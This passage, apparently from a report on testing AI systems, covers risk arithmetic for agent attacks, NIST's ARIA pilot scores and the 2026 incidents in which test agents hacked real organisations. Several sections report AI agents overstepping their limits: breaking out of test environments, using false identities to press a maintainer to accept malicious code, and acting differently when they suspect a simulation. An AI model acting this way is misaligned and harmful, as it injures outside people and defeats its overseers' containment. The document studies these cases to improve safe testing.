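P(attack gets through on a task) = P(task is of this kind) × P(model attempts an attack) × P(safeguards miss it)

The test estimates only the middle term, 29.2 per cent. If one task in 1,000 resembles the scenarios and the safeguards miss 5 per cent of attempts, about 15 attacks would get through per million tasks. If one task in 100 resembles them and the safeguards miss half of the attempts, about 1,460 would. Multiplying the first two terms also treats tasks unlike the scenarios as carrying no risk, which is a simplification.

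Even the middle term is uncertain, because many runs used up their budget while the model was still trying to create a fake account, and longer runs might have produced more attacks. Astra also sometimes noticed signs of a simulation. Souly and colleagues think this may have caused some of its behaviour, since a model may act differently if it believes nobody can be hurt.

Astra's behaviour depended heavily on the wording of the task. In the ten scenarios where it had misbehaved most in early tests, it acted against outsiders in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added a sentence stating that anything not listed was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. A company whose standard instructions contain such a sentence would need the rate measured with that sentence included, on scenarios that weren't selected for bad behaviour.

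The ranking of the two models may not carry over to other tasks either. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks and found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The two results are compatible if Astra behaves better on ordinary work but worse when a security exercise seems impossible. Unlike AISI, OpenAI was assessing its own product.

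Tests with safeguards off still matter to people who use the model that way, including researchers inside AI companies and outside testers with special access. They also show how much preventing harm depends on the classifiers. To measure the released product, AISI would have to rerun the same scenarios with the classifiers on, then look for ways around them.

### NIST's ARIA pilot and field testing

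NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme tests whole applications at three levels. In model testing, NIST sends the application a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary purpose. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The applications had to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals around a user's diet, or plan a journey.

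Seven annotators assessed 508 conversations, and the human testers also filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk:

| Application and task | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Field testers' own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 0.72 | 3.52 | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.58 | 5.00 |
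| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.56 | 2.03 |

The first three columns of scores come from the annotators. NIST warns against comparing the applications, because each did a different task. Within each row, fixed prompts indicated the lowest risk for travel and television but the highest for meals. The meal prompts may have been unusually hard, since they asked for hamburgers and hot dogs to suit one restriction after another. There were only eight meal prompts and three television prompts. Field testers rated the television application riskier than the annotators did, and the other two less risky.

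Human judgement adds uncertainty as well as cost. In 111 of the 964 annotations about risk, annotators could not tell whether a rule had been broken. They recorded a broken rule in 185 and no broken rule in 445. In the other 223, the question did not apply because of an earlier answer.

The pilot used spoilers as a harmless substitute for private or dangerous information, so a chatbot that kept a plot twist secret might still reveal a customer's address. The field testers were also following instructions in a test environment rather than using a product they had chosen. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that the programme is not for operational or certification testing, which fits a pilot of this size. The pilot's 508 conversations average about 73 per application. If an application never failed in 73 independent conversations, its failure rate could still be as high as 4 per cent. Showing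 with 95 per cent confidence that an application fails less than once in 1,000 conversations would take about 3,000 conversations without a failure.

In August 2026, NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* proposed a more general method for assessing real-world effects. An organisation works through four stages to design its own TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) assessment, choosing test events and tools that produce data on whatever it wants to measure. The draft, open for comments until 6 October, illustrates the method with a constructed example. The participants and scores above come from ARIA, so they are not evidence that the newer framework works.

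A field test of an attack needs more safeguards than a field test of a meal planner. The film website could let testers post altered reviews from marked accounts, process them with its normal software, and leave them out of the public scores. This would test the live classifier, corrector and posting limits without misleading anyone. But staff who knew about the test might respond faster than they would to a real attack.

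### Tests that reached real organisations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. The models had reached the internet from within, or while interacting with, an outside partner's test environment. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 runs. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, the earliest incident dated from April, and the models mistakenly assumed that they were still in a simulation.

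Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun its review after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Days later, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) described further cases from two independent testers, including AISI.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to pressure a software project's maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

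Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares are poor estimates of how often either model would do this again. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Errors in the task instructions had also led some agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed.

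AISI had deliberately given the agents in its test internet access to download tools, so none of them had to escape. It had also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. Willison found the outcome entirely unsurprising under those conditions. AISI concedes that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough. General security monitoring produced an alert after data had left the test system, and staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

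Containment therefore has to work even if a model ignores its instructions. AISI now plans to require a justification for any internet access, restrict connections tightly, and monitor runs live to block actions outside the agreed scope. It is also adding checks that each task has a permitted solution. Testers who rely on a partner's environment need to check its connections themselves, because a label such as "isolated" may be wrong. A safe default is to block every connection except those to the download sites the task needs, preferably using local copies of those sites.

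Tighter containment makes a test less realistic. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access and used invented network replies in the supply-chain test. A model may notice such substitutes, and hiding the setting is difficult even in a better environment. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity. Testers have to accept some loss of realism for dangerous actions, because people outside the test never agreed to take part.

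### Outside testers, disclosure and changing products

Independent testers face legal risks that a company's own staff do not. A company can reduce these risks with a safe harbour, a published promise not to sue or ban testers who follow stated rules. The rules need to specify which systems, methods and query rates the company allows, and how testers should handle any personal data they find. The promise covers only the company's own legal claims, so it can't authorise a test that reaches another organisation, as the incidents of 2026 did.

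Private access can also bias the published results if the company can veto publication. Suppose ten teams test a product, three find serious weaknesses, and the company blocks those three reports. The seven published reports would be accurate, but together they would make the product look far safer than it is. Agreements can avoid this by letting the company delay publication for a fixed period but not prevent it.

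The delay gives the company time to repair the weakness. Repairs to AI systems are harder to confirm than ordinary software repairs, because a new filter may block the reported wording but miss a paraphrase. Testers therefore need to retry the original attack along with variants the company has not seen. If the weakness comes from a model that many products use, the model's developer also has to warn the companies that built those products. Outsiders affected by a test need to be told as well. Before publishing, AISI notified GitHub, where its agents had acted, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left and to inform the users the agents had contacted.

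Fixing a flaw also makes the original result impossible to repeat on the current product. Once OpenAI fixes the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, nobody outside the company can check the 50 per cent success rate. A company could keep a copy of the tested version for auditors, but it would need to include the old filters and software as well as the old model. Without such a copy, later readers depend on the testers' records of the date, version, settings, every input and output, and how the testers judged success.

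When testers return to a product and get a different attack success rate, either the product or their test may have changed. To help tell which, they can run the same attack on an unchanged open model each time as a control. If the product's rate falls from 50 to 20 per cent between March and June while the open model's stays at 60, the product or its defences have probably changed. If both rates fall by a similar amount, the cause may be an altered script or a stricter judge.
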